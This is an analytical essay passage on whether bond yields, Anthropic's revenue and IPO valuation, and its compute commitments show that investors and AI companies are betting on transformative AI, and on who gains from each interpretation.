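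The test is much less sensitive to uncertain beliefs. In the same model, a bond that pays out in 30 years is worth almost nothing to someone who will by then be either dead or extremely rich. If the probability of such a transformation is p, the bond loses at most a fraction p of its price, and its yearly yield rises by at most:

increase in yield = −ln(1 − p) / 30

| Probability of transformation within 30 years | Largest increase in the yield |
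|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 25% | 1.0 percentage point |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 7.7 percentage points |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that bond investors did not consider transformative AI nearly certain. A 10 per cent probability would be hard to detect, because inflation policy and government borrowing regularly move real yields by more than the 0.35 points it would add. But 10 per cent is ten times the probability needed to justify the $55 billion cluster in the earlier example. Stock investors could therefore finance an enormous amount of compute because they believed transformative AI was possible, even if that probability was too low to detect in bond yields.

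In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks, whereas stronger belief in explosive growth should raise them. In their model, the fall means investors lowered either their growth forecast or the probability they gave to extreme outcomes, good or bad.

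The new models may have been less impressive than investors had feared or hoped. But the sample contains few releases, and other economic news can easily move yields in the same weeks. The study also ends before the agents of 2026. It does not support the idea that each new model persuades markets that transformation is near, though the large AI companies could still be acting on that belief.

The risk of extinction makes market prices even harder to interpret. thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so an investor who takes that risk seriously gains nothing by pricing it into either.

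### Whether ordinary demand explains the spending

The main rival explanation is that companies buy compute because customers pay for it. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, each dollar it spent on compute brought in $2.08 of revenue in the second quarter, up from $0.40 in early 2025. A company with those results and more customers than it could serve would want more chips even if it did not expect transformative AI.

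Near-term commitments fit this explanation. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter. To keep that share while paying the $70.7 billion due in the following year, it would need revenue of about $122 billion. Quarterly growth of 25 per cent would be enough. That is demanding, but it is below the 47 per cent growth of the third quarter and does not require economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

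Commitments through 2030 are more speculative. If Anthropic pays half of the $900.9 billion by then, its payments after September 2027 will average about $117 billion a year. To keep them at the same share of revenue, it would need revenue of roughly $200 billion a year. That is close to its reported forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which an Observer commentary calls probably realistic. Revenue of $200 billion would be less than 0.2 per cent of last year's world economic output of $118 trillion.

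Even Anthropic's share price is compatible with ordinary commercial success. The investment bank Oppenheimer forecasts that Anthropic will have revenue of $275.1 billion and operating margins above 20 per cent in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket*. That implies an operating profit of at least $55 billion. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting all potential shares, which is at most about 27 times that profit. This is a high valuation, but investors have paid similar multiples for other fast-growing technology companies. This counts against the argument in Gruber's (2026) *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that the offering makes sense only for someone who expects Anthropic to win a race to superintelligence.

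The demand explanation is also open to doubt, for good reasons. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, when compute costs grew faster than revenue. The economist Torsten Slok told the Los Angeles Times that AI has brought no financial payoff to American companies outside technology. If he is right, customers are also buying on expectations, and their demand is not independent evidence that the spending is sound. Two customers reportedly supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit.

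Most of Anthropic's compute also goes to research and training rather than to serving customers. Anthropic tells investors that it has to keep releasing models to stay competitive, so this spending need not be a bet on transformative AI. In the first half of 2026, it had about $10.8 billion left after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. That was enough to cover its compute for training, research and internal use, which cost at least $5.9 billion, but not all of its other costs as well.

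#### Figures that would separate the explanations

Both explanations predict rising spending while revenue is growing quickly, so the most informative evidence would come from a period when revenue and expected timelines diverged. If sales slowed but executives still thought transformative AI was near, a company motivated by customer demand would cut its compute orders, while one motivated by timelines would keep them.

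Anthropic will soon face such a choice. Its deal with Musk's company is now worth up to $120.5 billion and will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The no-cancellation periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side may leave on 90 days' notice. Keeping the full capacity would be evidence of a larger bet if sales were weak, but not much evidence if they were growing.

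Companies could also disclose what each generation of models costs, including failed experiments, and how much profit it earns before the next one replaces it. Repeated losses that only a transformative successor could recover would support the belief explanation. The share of idle chips would help show whether customers want the new capacity. The revenue assumptions behind payments due after 2030 would also help, since nobody can extrapolate current demand to 2045 with much confidence.

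UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes notes worth up to $42 billion that Anthropic may issue to Broadcom to cover lease payments. The interest rate is 9 per cent, but if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom could convert the notes into shares at a discount. Disappointing sales would therefore make capital more expensive just when Anthropic needed it most, even if its researchers were making good progress.

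### Who gains from each answer

Large AI companies and their suppliers benefit if people think compute is essential, because it helps them raise money and makes it harder for smaller rivals to look credible. Broadcom, AMD, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, which all make or sell hardware or computing services that AI companies need, bought Anthropic shares in the private sale. Broadcom has also agreed to guarantee part of a $63 billion purchase of its own equipment for Anthropic to lease, and could be liable for about $43 billion.

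OpenAI uses results in a similar way. The Paypers reports that OpenAI told investors in October that growth had accelerated since the launch of Astra, the model that its president had linked with AGI. It was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new investment. Aschenbrenner's fund gains if other investors come to share his forecast, whether or not it proves right. Apparently neutral data can also come from an interested party. Menlo Ventures, which estimates that Anthropic has 55 per cent of business spending on access to language models, is an Anthropic investor.

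Smaller laboratories have the opposite interest. They cannot match the largest training runs, so they need investors to believe that better ideas can outperform more compute. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by the time he told Patel that the age of scaling was over. LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end, raised about $1 billion in 2026 for a company that builds world models. Anthropic spent about two and a half times the two companies' combined funding on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

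A financial interest does not make an argument wrong, and people often invest because they already believe the argument. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. The seven founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. If their stakes are equal, the two sold just over 1 per cent of theirs. Selling so little suggests confidence in Anthropic, but it does not show whether they expect transformative AI or just a very profitable software company.

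Amodei has also argued publicly for slower development, which could reduce sales of new models. But according to thezvi, Anthropic's filing makes clear that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. An industry-wide slowdown would cost Anthropic less than slowing down alone and might protect it from newer competitors, so Anthropic has some commercial interest even in this warning.
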